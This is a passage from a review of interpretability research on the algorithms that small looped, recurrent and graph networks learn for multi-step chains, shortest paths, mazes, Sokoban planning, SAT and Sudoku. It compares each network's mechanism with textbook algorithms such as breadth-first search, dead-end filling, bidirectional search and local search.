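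Networks trained with few loops, however, lose accuracy when they run for too long. Their accuracy fell from 97 to 78 per cent on reorderings of four objects and collapsed on addition modulo 60. These networks do not settle on a correct answer, so the proof about fixed points does not apply to them, and measurements of their late loops could be informative. Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping after n/v loops, when the frontier should have reached the end. On longer lists, this rule was nearly as accurate as choosing the best number of loops in hindsight.

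### Other procedures in small models

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) uses a task with no ordered list of positions for a frontier to move along. The network reads the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order and must report which node lies H hops from a given start. For eight hops, a network with 16 loops made about one hop per loop in two of three training runs and finished by loop 12. In the third run, it reached the answer by loop 10, but probes never found hops 2 to 7. A network with four loops made several hops in each loop. Here too, the number of steps per loop adapts to the number of loops used in training.

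An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers, trained for comparison, failed at the learning rate that suited the looped network but usually succeeded at a lower one. At the lower rate, probes for a four-hop problem detected none of the later nodes in the first 25 layers and all of them between layers 26 and 30. So weight sharing seems to spread the steps more evenly through the computation.

Sesodia and colleagues also patched in the state from a run on the same ring with a different starting node. The looped network then gave the other run's answer every time, if the patch came late enough. But this would also happen if the state already contained that answer. A stricter test takes the state from a run on a different ring, so the network has to continue from the node in the patched state along the links of its original ring. Only one of five networks did so.

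Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found two different procedures in small looped transformers that follow a chain of relations between entities. One network had an advancing frontier, like the networks of Zhang and colleagues. The other kept the current entity at a single position, the marker where it reads out the answer, and applied the next relation to it in each loop. This second network performs one step per loop, although no result moves along the list. The two networks differ in several aspects of their design and training, so it is unclear which difference determines the procedure.

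Both networks work on chains somewhat longer than those in training but fail on much longer ones. The frontier network can become unable to use an intermediate entity that is still readable from its state. After extra loops, the logit lens still identified one such entity 96.9 per cent of the time, but the network's score for the next step had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed direction to the state restored the score.

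A network can succeed on longer inputs without working step by step. Liang and colleagues trained networks to repeatedly replace a value s with s × x + 1, modulo a fixed number, using a new multiplier x each time. If the modulus is 50 and two successive multipliers are 10 and 5, the result is 6 whatever s was, because 5 × (10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6. A network can therefore ignore everything before those two steps. With modulus 50, their networks could give correct answers on longer inputs while the early intermediate values were barely readable. When the task did not allow this shortcut, the networks that kept the current value in one place showed much more complete sequences of steps.

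### What researchers have tested in large models

The speed law comes from networks with at most 25 million parameters, trained from scratch on tasks with a correct value at every position. Zhang and colleagues left out Huginn and Ouro because their tokenization and answer format would confound the measurement. According to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), most studies of looped language models cover only one to three of them, usually including Huginn or Ouro.

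The closest measurement in a large model is of when each token's hidden state stops changing. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that tokens in Huginn settle after different numbers of loops, and that this number is only weakly correlated with the token's position in the text (rank correlation 0.14). Some tokens settled before earlier ones. If tokens settled strictly from left to right, the correlation would be much stronger. But Huginn might still behave differently on a serial task, because the meaning of a word in ordinary text does not depend on every previous word the way a running product depends on every previous operation.

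*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) reports similar variation in a language model with 57 million parameters. Half of the tokens had settled by loop 6, and about 10 per cent were still changing at loop 8, the average number of loops in training. Spaces settled first and content words last. Stopping each token once its prediction stabilised took an average of 4.94 loops and gave the same quality as running eight loops for every token. This suggests that the model uses its later loops for harder predictions, although the result comes from a single training run and does not show what those loops compute.

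Sesodia and colleagues offer two reasons why the search in Huginn may have found so little. In their networks, the logit lens followed every hop in only one training run for each number of loops, whereas probes found the hops far more often. Huginn was also trained with a varying number of loops, so it had no fixed number to match its steps to. Testing these explanations would require probes and patching on a serial task that Huginn can solve.

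The question may take a different form in newer models. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, built a looped language model with 20 billion parameters that applies each layer twice before moving to the next. The model never repeats the whole stack of layers, so any step of an algorithm would have to fit within one repeated layer or extend across several different layers.

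## How do networks find paths and plan moves?

Breadth-first search is the textbook way to find a shortest path through a network of links. It marks the start, then every node one link away, then every node two links away, and so on, recording which node led to each new one. When it reaches the goal, it traces these records back to the start. The resulting path is a shortest one because the search reaches every node by the fewest possible links.

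The best-studied path-finding networks don't appear to work this way. A small transformer seems to measure distances on a kind of map of the links, a maze solver mostly erases dead ends, and a network that plays a box-pushing game builds its plans from both ends at once.

### Shortest paths from a map of the links

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The input lists every link as a pair of nodes followed by a marker token, then gives the start and the goal. The transformer writes out the path one node at a time. It has only two layers, so any procedure with many repeated steps must spread them across output tokens. One-layer transformers failed at the task. The test set contained about 500,000 examples, all on graphs missing from the training set. The researchers kept shuffling the links and renaming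 the nodes so that memorising labels wouldn't help.

If each layer carried out one round of breadth-first search, two layers could search only two links ahead. Cohen and colleagues found no sign of dynamic programming, which builds answers for distant nodes from stored answers for nearer ones, as Bellman–Ford does. They contrast this with Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues' finding that a six-layer transformer for binary trees repeats a mechanism from layer to layer.

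They based their own account on two observations. In the second layer, one attention head drew mainly on the markers of links at the current node, and another on the markers of links at the goal. After the first layer, the markers' hidden states formed a map on which links close together in the graph were also near each other. Distances on this map correlated at 0.92 with distances from a spectral embedding, a standard way to assign coordinates to the parts of a graph.

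The embedding starts from the line graph, which has a node for every link of the original graph and joins two nodes if their links share an end. For example, if nodes A, B and C form a triangle and a fourth node D is linked only to C, the links are AB, BC, CA and CD. The line graph joins every pair of these except AB and CD, which share no end.

The next step is to write the line graph as a table called the normalised Laplacian. The diagonal entries are 1. The entry for two links that share an end is −1/√(de), where d and e are the numbers of neighbours the two links have in the line graph. All other entries are 0.

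| | AB | BC | CA | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |
| BC | −0.41 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| CA | −0.41 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.41 |
| CD | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a list of numbers, one per link, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The factor that scales it is its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small but not zero, the eigenvector's values change gradually between neighbouring links, so they are useful as coordinates. Here the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenvector assigns 0.71 to AB, 0 to BC and CA, and −0.71 to CD.

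Cohen and colleagues turned their observations into a program, Spectral Line Navigation, which works as follows:

1. Compute the coordinates of every link from one or more eigenvectors.
2. Collect the links at the current node and the links at the goal.
3. Measure the distance on the map from each link at the current node to each link at the goal.
4. Cross the link at the current node that has the smallest distance, then return to step 2 unless this node is the goal.

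To get from A to D, the program measures how far each link at A is from CD, the only link at D. AB is 1.41 away and CA is 0.71 away, so the program crosses CA to C. CD is one of the links at C, at distance zero, so the program crosses it and stops. This two-link path avoids the detour through B.

### Does equal accuracy mean the same procedure?

The transformer found a shortest path in 99.42 per cent of test cases and Spectral Line Navigation in 99.32 per cent. The similar scores are weak evidence that they use the same procedure, since breadth-first search would score 100 per cent, which is also within a percentage point of the transformer's score. We can't tell from the scores whether the two methods fail on the same cases, because one could succeed where the other fails in anywhere from 0.1 to 1.26 per cent of cases.

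The program's score also overstates how well it would do on a new graph. A single eigenvector was enough for roughly 80 per cent of the graphs, and for the others Cohen and colleagues added more until the program found the shortest path. Someone using the program on a new graph would not know when to stop adding them. A fairer test would fix the number in advance, perhaps at four, which gave the closest match to the map in most of the transformers.

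The transformer's steps also differ from the program's. The transformer attends less to the link it has just crossed, which Cohen and colleagues interpret as a way to avoid turning back. The program has no such rule, so it would go back across a link if no other link at the new node were closer to the goal. The transformer's map also matches the program's only on average. A marker can draw only on links listed before it, so the researchers averaged the transformer's distances over 100 shuffled versions of each graph, but the transformer has to find its path from a single version. They also don't explain how one layer could compute the coordinates, given that the usual methods for finding eigenvectors are iterative.

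The best support comes from a prediction by Cohen and colleagues. They reasoned that to represent the whole Laplacian, the hidden state needs more numbers than the graph has links. Graphs of 10 nodes have up to 45 links, and transformers with 64 numbers per token learned the task while those with 32 failed. With 32 numbers, training succeeded on graphs of up to 25 links but failed when the limit was 35. However, many other methods that keep track of every link would also need more room for graphs with more links. Patching would be a more direct test. If researchers moved one link's hidden state to another place on the map, the transformer should change its route in a predictable way.

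Spectral path-finding predates the work of Cohen and colleagues, who cite Steinerberger's *A Spectral Approach to the Shortest Path Problem* (2020). Steinerberger's method gives coordinates to nodes instead of links. It removes the goal's row and column from the graph's ordinary Laplacian, takes the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and sets the goal's own value to zero. It then starts at the first node and repeatedly moves to the neighbour with the lowest value until it reaches the goal. In the example with goal D, nodes A and B both get 1 and C gets 0.73, so a path from A goes to C and then to D.

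Steinerberger proved that this method always reaches the goal and that it finds the shortest path on trees, which are graphs without loops. On other graphs, its paths can be longer than necessary. On one map-like graph it took 22 steps where 17 were enough, although its paths between random pairs of nodes were only 0.08 steps too long on average. Yancey and Yancey (2021), in *Remarks on the Spectral Approach to Finding Short Paths*, later constructed graphs on which its paths become arbitrarily long even though the start and goal stay a fixed distance apart. These results do not automatically apply to Spectral Line Navigation, which computes one map for all goals, but they are a reason not to expect high accuracy on 10-node graphs to last on larger ones. Cohen and colleagues describe their program as the first to use the Laplacian of the line graph for this purpose, which would make it a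 new variant of a known idea.

### Maze solvers that fill dead ends

Mazes are a common test for networks that repeat one update rule, including the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the next section discusses. The network receives the maze as an image and must mark the squares on the path from start to goal. Convolutional networks of this kind compute each square's new state from the squares around it, with the same weights everywhere, so they can run on mazes of any size.

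In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on 9-by-9 mazes and tested them on 13-by-13 mazes. With the 20 iterations used in training, the networks solved about half of the larger mazes, and with five more they solved over 70 per cent. Much longer runs tended to ruin the answer. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) fixed this with two changes. They fed the maze into every iteration, and they often started training from a half-finished state after a random number of iterations, so that the network's behaviour could not depend on how many iterations had already run. A network trained on 9-by-9 mazes could then solve 201-by-201 mazes, although its training did not specify what any single iteration should do.

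Much of its behaviour fits a known algorithm called dead-end filling, which fills in open squares that have only one open neighbour, other than the start and the goal. This creates new dead ends, which it fills in turn. Suppose the path runs from the start through squares a and b to the goal, with one side branch from a through c to d and another from b to e. The first round fills d and e, the second fills c, and only the path remains. Without the wall between d and b, the squares a, c, d and b would form a loop with no dead end, so the algorithm would fill only e and leave both routes from a to b.

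*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post by a researcher at the safety organisation FAR AI, plots the output of such a network after each of 40 iterations on a 33-by-33 maze. The author worked out the dead-end-filling procedure from the plots and learned only afterwards, from Wikipedia, that it was a known algorithm, which could otherwise have been mistaken for a new one. *NeuralSolver* (2024) reports that another recurrent maze network also seems to start from the dead ends and work on them in parallel.

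For a stricter comparison, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, ran dead-end filling and the network of Bansal and colleagues on 143,000 mazes and got identical outputs in 98.8 per cent of cases. On mazes without loops, this agreement is weak evidence that the two use the same method, because there is only one correct path and every good solver finds it. Mazes with loops are more informative, because the network makes the same mistake as dead-end filling and leaves the loops in its answer, even when it runs for longer.

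But the network behaves differently from dead-end filling when the start is not a dead end. Dead-end filling never fills the start, so extra openings there don't affect it. The network's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes, however, fell from 100 to 72 per cent, and fell further with each additional opening. In training the start had always had exactly one open neighbour, so the loss could not penalise a rule that relied on this. Knutson and colleagues found no pattern in the failures and conclude that the network has learned dead-end filling only approximately. With 3,000 iterations it solved every test maze up to 99 by 99, so varying only maze size, as earlier researchers did, would not have revealed these failures.

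They also tried to teach the network about loops by randomly removing walls from the training mazes. Removing 1 per cent of the walls, which puts a loop in about one 9-by-9 maze in seven, greatly improved accuracy on test mazes with loops. But the retrained networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their outputs no longer resembled any algorithm the researchers could identify.

After 3,000 iterations on 39-by-39 mazes, the successful network's hidden state was alternating between two values in all 100 cases, though the decoded path stayed correct. A program that waits for the hidden state to stop changing would therefore never stop this network. A second network, which Anil and colleagues built to settle from any starting state, reached a fixed point every time but solved fewer of the largest mazes. So a fixed point is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

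Dead-end filling suits convolutional networks because they can work on every dead end at once. Graph networks update every node at once, and they too tend towards parallel strategies. Those that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained without step-by-step supervision moved away from the one-item-at-a-time order of many textbook algorithms.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

Solving a maze requires finding a single path. Sokoban also requires planning how to move several boxes that can block each other. The player pushes the boxes around a grid and onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

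Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a recurrent network that plays this game. The network learned by reinforcement learning, finding moves that earned rewards without being given the rules or a search method. Before every move, it runs three convolutional layers three times. Earlier researchers had suspected that it plans, partly because it solved more levels when they gave it extra iterations before its first move.

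The network's hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of a plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the plan includes pushing a box right from there. Among the path channels, 20 describe box movements, 10 describe player movements, and 29 combine several directions.

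Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover those 10 to 50 moves ahead. This division matters when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the later push until the first box has passed, and the short-term channel then stores it.

The network builds a plan with convolutional weights that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. First, the layers that read the image activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Forward kernels then extend the plan from a box in the direction of the push, and backward kernels extend it from the target in the opposite direction. The table shows an idealised "box right" channel for a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, where each arrow marks a planned push.

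| Round | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | → | | | | → | |
| 2 | → | → | | → | → | |
| 3 | → | → | → | → | → | |

Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn a corner. These kernels are weaker than the ones for straight lines, so the network's paths tend to go straight until something blocks the way.

Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the path channels. The kernels that extend a plan also spread these negative values back along it, erasing the last few squares and letting an alternative grow. In one 20-by-20 level, the path from the target ran up a corridor, turned right and hit a wall. Negative values from the wall erased the turn, and the path continued from an earlier junction. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and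 planned to push the box through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the plan from weakening in 85 per cent of tested cases in long-term channels, but only 49 per cent in short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes.

Part of that work is choosing between paths. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, so a slightly stronger direction soon suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

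### How strong is the evidence for the plan?

In an ablation test, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the channels recompute whatever they could from the current board and the rest of the network. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also ablated random sets of 37 of them, and the solve rate fell by 41.3 per cent. Most of the network's long-term memory for the plan therefore seems to be in the path channels.

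They then edited channels in 10,000 game situations to make the network choose a different move. The table shows how often this worked. "Next move" channels extract the coming move from the plan and pass it to the output.

| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, whole board | 99.7 |
| Next-move channels, player's square | 98.9 |
| Box and player path channels | 88.1 |
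| Box path channels only | 86.3 |
| Player path channels only | 53.2 |
| Direction from a probe for box moves | 82.5 |
| Direction from a probe for player moves | 20.7 |

The scores near 100 per cent are weak evidence of planning because those channels lie just before the output. The score for the box channels is better evidence because they hold the plan itself, although the test checks only the next move in the route. The player channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, which partly explains their low score. They still did much better than the probe, which also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the player's moves.

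The most convincing test used the recovered algorithm to repair a failure. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on a 40-by-40 level its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. If the kernels extend the plan, stronger kernels should extend it further. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, and the network solved the level. They used a probe to read the moves because the original output layer fits only 10-by-10 boards. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer abandon bad paths. The repair supports their account of how plans grow, but the failure at 1.4 shows that growth and pruning depend on a delicate balance between weights.

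### Where the planner departs from textbook search

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the procedure as similar to bidirectional search, which runs one search from the start and another from the goal until they meet. The textbook version treats every arrangement of the whole board as a node. Four boxes and a player on an open area of 8 by 8 squares have about 38 million arrangements. Instead of listing these, the Sokoban network stores numbers for individual squares and directions, and works on the paths of several boxes at once.

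| | Bidirectional breadth-first search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What it searches | Arrangements of the whole board | Pushes from individual squares |
| Record of progress | Lists of arrangements already reached | Activations in the path channels |
| At an obstacle | Continues from other listed arrangements | Negative values erase part of the path |
| Choice of path | Fewest moves | Usually the first path to connect |

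The last difference can lead the network to choose a longer path. Paths grow by a limited number of squares in each round, so a short one normally connects first. To separate a path's length from how soon it connects, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished paths in the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one, which had the stronger activation when it reached the target. When the longer path was missing three squares instead of two, the network chose the shorter one.

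The network prefers short paths because they connect sooner, not because it compares their lengths, even though the training reward included a small penalty for every move. Taufeeque and colleagues count the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and regard this as a harmless case in which the learned goal differs from the reward. The experiment supports the narrower claim that path length does not decide between plans. Whether the activations amount to a goal depends on how one defines "goal".

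The main parts of the procedure recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, and most of these also had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. But they could not label 21 of the original network's 96 channels. They consider these channels not very useful, though the ablation that caused the 10.5 per cent drop also included 16 others, so it does not show how much the 21 contribute. The network also sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, which saves walking. The recovered algorithm does not explain how the network decides when to switch, or why moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

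## What do networks that solve logic puzzles compute?

In a logic puzzle, every value has to fit all the rules at once. A textbook solver fills in one value at a time and removes it if it leads to a contradiction. The networks that researchers have studied most closely keep a provisional value for every unknown and revise them all together. Nobody has written down the rule that any of the best-known networks uses to revise its values.

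### Satisfiability and textbook search

The standard form of a logic puzzle is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of variables, which can be true or false, and clauses, each of which lists alternatives. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, give an example with two clauses:

(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)

An assignment solves the problem if it makes at least one alternative true in every clause. Setting x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ to false works, as do three of the other seven assignments.

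Most solvers in practical use guess, deduce and backtrack. Suppose the example has a third clause, (x₁ or not x₃), and the solver first guesses that x₁ is false. The first clause then forces x₂ to be false, and the second forces x₃ to be true. This violates the third clause, so the solver goes back and makes x₁ true, which satisfies the first and third clauses. Making x₂ true satisfies the second. Modern solvers also turn the reason for each contradiction into a new clause, which stops them from repeating the mistake. If every branch fails, the solver has proved that no solution exists.

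Local search, a different known method, starts from a random assignment and flips one variable at a time, mostly choosing flips that satisfy more clauses. It can find solutions quickly but can never prove that none exist.

### NeuroSAT

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) describes NeuroSAT, a message-passing network trained only to predict whether a problem has a solution. The network has a node for every clause and every literal, which is a variable or its negation. In each iteration, every clause updates its state using messages from its literals. Every literal then updates its state using messages from the clauses that contain it and the state of its negation. After 26 iterations, a small network scores each literal, and the average score determines the prediction.

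The training signal was a single bit per problem, indicating whether the problem was solvable. To rule out shortcuts, the researchers trained on pairs of problems, one solvable and one not, that differed only in whether one of about a thousand literals was negated.

NeuroSAT correctly classified 85 per cent of new problems with 40 variables. On a solvable problem, the scores typically favour "unsolvable" slightly for several iterations, then almost all switch to strongly favouring "solvable". The literals' states now form two clusters. Selsam and colleagues solved 70 per cent of the solvable problems by making the literals in one cluster true and those in the other false, although the training data had never included a solution. More iterations helped with larger problems. With 200 variables, NeuroSAT solved under 10 per cent of the solvable problems in 26 iterations and 25 per cent in four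 times as many.

Selsam and colleagues also tested NeuroSAT on 4,888 solvable problems about graphs, such as colouring the nodes so that no two neighbours match. NeuroSAT solved 85 per cent of them. Survey Propagation, a known message-passing algorithm for SAT, solved none on its own, which they took as a sign that NeuroSAT had learned a "qualitatively different algorithm". The comparison is evidence that NeuroSAT didn't learn Survey Propagation, but it isn't evidence against other known methods. When no solution exists, NeuroSAT keeps searching indefinitely, unlike a backtracking solver but like local search.

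The procedure a network learns also depends on its training data. When every unsolvable training problem contained one of three small contradictions, a network with the same architecture learned to detect those contradictions instead of searching for solutions.

### Is it a continuous relaxation?

*Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) proposes that NeuroSAT works like a semidefinite relaxation, a known method for satisfying as many clauses as possible. The method replaces each true-or-false variable with one that can vary continuously.

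To see how it works, write each variable as y = 1 for true or −1 for false, and add a constant y₀ = 1 that stands for "true". The clause (x₁ or not x₂) then has the value

(3 + y₀y₁ − y₀y₂ + y₁y₂) / 4

which is 0 if x₁ is false and x₂ is true, and 1 in the other three cases. The relaxation replaces every y with an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions, and every product with the cosine of the angle between two arrows. If all the arrows are perpendicular, the clause has the value 3/4, the same as its chance of being true under a random assignment.

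The solver starts with random arrows and turns them to increase the total over all clauses. It then rounds each arrow to true if it points roughly the same way as y₀ and to false otherwise. For clauses with two literals, a version of this rounding is guaranteed to satisfy, on average, at least about 87.8 per cent as many clauses as the best possible assignment.

NeuroSAT's states resemble these arrows in several ways. They start out mixed and separate into two clusters, and the true literals of different problems end up in the same region. When Hůla and colleagues removed the scoring network and predicted solvability from how well the clusters separated, the predictions were just as accurate. They also calculated the relaxation's total from NeuroSAT's states and found that it rose over the iterations.

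Mojžíšek and colleagues tracked the number of unsatisfied clauses in a related network trained on solutions. The number fell steeply at first and then slowly. On problems with 40 variables and about 228 clauses, a random assignment leaves about 21 clauses unsatisfied. The network trained on solutions left an average of 0.98, and one trained without solutions left 0.81. The lowest possible average was 0.5, because half the problems had no solution.

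These observations don't identify the procedure. Local search would also reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses, and any solver that stored its answer as two opposite clusters would eventually raise the relaxation's total.

There is also a clear difference. The semidefinite relaxation is convex, which means that it has no local optima below the best value. The networks do get stuck, and their success depends on the random start. With one start, Hůla and colleagues' version of NeuroSAT solved 80 per cent of solvable 40-variable problems, and with 32 starts it solved 89 per cent. On Sudokus written as SAT problems, the figures were 17.5 and 47 per cent. (Reaching different solutions from different starts would not by itself be a difference, since a convex problem can have several equally good optima.)

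Hůla and colleagues also trained a network directly on an objective like the relaxation's, but it classified only about 73 per cent of problems correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the network trained on one bit. They acknowledge that the precise mechanism is unknown, and Mojžíšek and colleagues leave deriving the network's equations from an explicit objective to future work. The relaxation is therefore a helpful comparison but does not yet predict the network's next state.

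### The two states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-known network for Sudoku is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 27 million parameters and two hidden states. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, write its updates as

new z_L = f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

new z_H = f_H(z_H, z_L)

where x is the encoded puzzle. The low-level state z_L changes several times for every change in the high-level state z_H, and the network produces its answer from z_H. A few such cycles make up one step, and the network runs for up to 16 steps. After training on 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them, it solves 55 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus.

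Having two states doesn't seem to make the HRM more accurate, since a recurrent transformer with a single state did slightly better. But it does let researchers intervene on each state separately, and Rodrigues and Kang found that what each state does depends on the task.

In Sudoku, the high-level state carries the developing solution. Freezing it near the start reduced the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. Inserting the high-level state from another puzzle shifted the answer towards that puzzle's clues. Zeroing the high-level state did the most damage at the last step, but this is weak evidence because the network produces its answer from that state.

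In mazes, the low-level state carries the path until the end. From the fourth step onwards, replacing it with the state from another maze destroyed 43 to 56 per cent of valid paths, while replacing the high-level state did little until the last step. Zeroing the high-level state at every step, however, did more damage than zeroing the low-level state, cutting the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points compared with 8.5. This may be because the network can rebuild a zeroed low-level state from the maze and the high-level state, whereas a state from another maze gives it the wrong path.

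Rodrigues and Kang then looked for individual variables. Probes predicted whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule with about 88 per cent accuracy, and whether a maze path was valid with up to 96 per cent accuracy. But removing the probes' directions from the hidden state did no more harm than removing random ones. The network may not use those directions, or it may also store the same information in many others.

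They also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If a small set of features carried out the computation, removing the most active ones should hurt performance more than removing random ones. The table shows the change in percentage points after removing 50 features. ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of visual pattern puzzles.

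| Task | 50 most active features | 50 random features |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct cells | +1.27 | +1.28 |

The HRM's unusual training, which adjusts the weights using only the last update of each state, might have explained this. Rodrigues and Kang therefore trained a version on Sudoku using all the updates within a step. Removing features now lowered performance by almost 30 points, but removing the most active ones still had about the same effect as removing random ones (29.64 against 29.63 points). Ranking features by their effect on the output, rather than by activity, might still find a small important set.

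They conclude that the HRM performs "constraint-aware iterative refinement" of a solution that is spread across its hidden state.

### Refining or guessing?

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, had described the same model very differently. Averaged over many Sudokus, its error falls smoothly from step to step. On a single hard puzzle, the error soon levels off for many steps, then either drops suddenly to zero or never does. These patterns are compatible, because if ten puzzles each go from wrong to right in one jump, at ten different steps, their average error falls gradually. Rodrigues and Kang's smooth curves of the HRM's average accuracy therefore don't show that it refines any single answer gradually.

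Ren and Liu found that some hidden states wander without settling, while others settle on a false fixed point, where the network stops changing a wrong answer. To understand these failures, they counted conflicts. A digit that appears k times in the same row, column or box adds k − 1, so three 5s in one row add 2. In the case they mapped, the count rose slightly on the way from the false fixed point to the true one before falling to zero. The false point was a shallow local minimum, much like those that trap local search algorithms. They say it is premature to conclude that the HRM minimises this count.

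A later example shows that the conflict count can't be the whole objective. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) describes a similar network that nearly stopped changing at a wrong answer. Every row, column and box was correct, so the count was zero, but the network had overwritten one of the puzzle's clues.

Ren and Liu's main argument that the HRM guesses is that extra attempts improve its accuracy so much. They relabelled the digits to create nine more versions of each puzzle, ran ten saved copies of the model from different points in training, and took a majority vote. Together with easier puzzles in training, this raised accuracy from 55.0 to 96.9 per cent. The easier puzzles also fixed the HRM's occasional failure to solve a Sudoku with a single blank cell.

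But repeated attempts also help local search, which is very different from blind guessing. A Sudoku with 55 blank cells can be filled in more than 10⁵² ways, so a network that solves it within 16 steps must be using the rules to choose its candidates.

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, support the claim of a sudden jump but not the claim that a failed puzzle is a wrong guess. They tested the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller successor to the HRM, on 1,000 hard Sudokus. Running it for 512 steps instead of 16 raised the share solved from 59.2 to 87.5 per cent in a version with attention, and from 74.4 to 91.9 per cent in one without, so most of the apparent failures were unfinished computations. In the version with attention, for 99.3 per cent of the puzzles solved after step 16, the high-level state changed most at the step that solved the puzzle.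 The state then largely settled.

Half of these late solutions came within 46 further steps. If the chance of success were the same at every step, a quarter would come within 19 steps and another quarter would take more than 92. The actual figures were 17 and 114, which is roughly what repeated attempts would produce, although differences between puzzles could produce a similar spread.

The network's behavior fits a search that moves between nearly correct answers until it reaches a correct one. This description fits both sets of evidence better than "refinement", which poorly describes how the error changes on a hard puzzle, or "guessing", which doesn't capture how the network finds its candidates.

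Even "constraint-aware iterative refinement" describes a class of algorithms. It includes both local search, which changes one variable at a time, and relaxation, which adjusts all of them slightly. Gradient descent, by contrast, is specific enough for us to predict that x goes from 0 to 1.5 in the first worked example. A comparable description of the HRM would have to let researchers predict which cells change next. For instance, if they patched a second 5 into a row, they should be able to predict which of the two 5s the network will replace.

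### A transformer trained on a solver's steps

Probes and single neurons reveal much more about a Sudoku network trained on written solution steps. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on records of a conventional solver's steps. Each placement of a digit in a cell is one token, and special markers show where the solver starts or abandons a branch. The transformer completed 97.5 per cent of new puzzles.

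The transformer's hidden state is organised around Sudoku's row, column and box rules. Probes could read with perfect accuracy whether each digit was already present in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, a total of 243 facts, but were only 80 per cent accurate at reading the digit in each cell. When Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the state to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, the transformer's preferred next move changed in 99 per cent of cases.

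They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that detect a "naked single", a cell with only one possible digit left. Each neuron responds to one cell, and every cell has at least one neuron. On boards with two naked singles, disabling the neurons for the cell that the transformer was about to fill cut the probability of the right move by 0.59 and hardly affected the score for the other cell.

This amounts to a recovered algorithm for one kind of move, and it matches the first rule that the solver in the training data applies. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not explain how the transformer chooses a cell to guess or when it backtracks. The contrast also does not prove that written steps make networks easier to interpret, because the studies differed in other ways. Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer trained on 2.7 million puzzles and the HRM on 1,000. In their interventions, Kniazev and Fijalkow set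 specific facts to new values, whereas Rodrigues and Kang removed directions.

### Solving the same puzzles with an explicit rule

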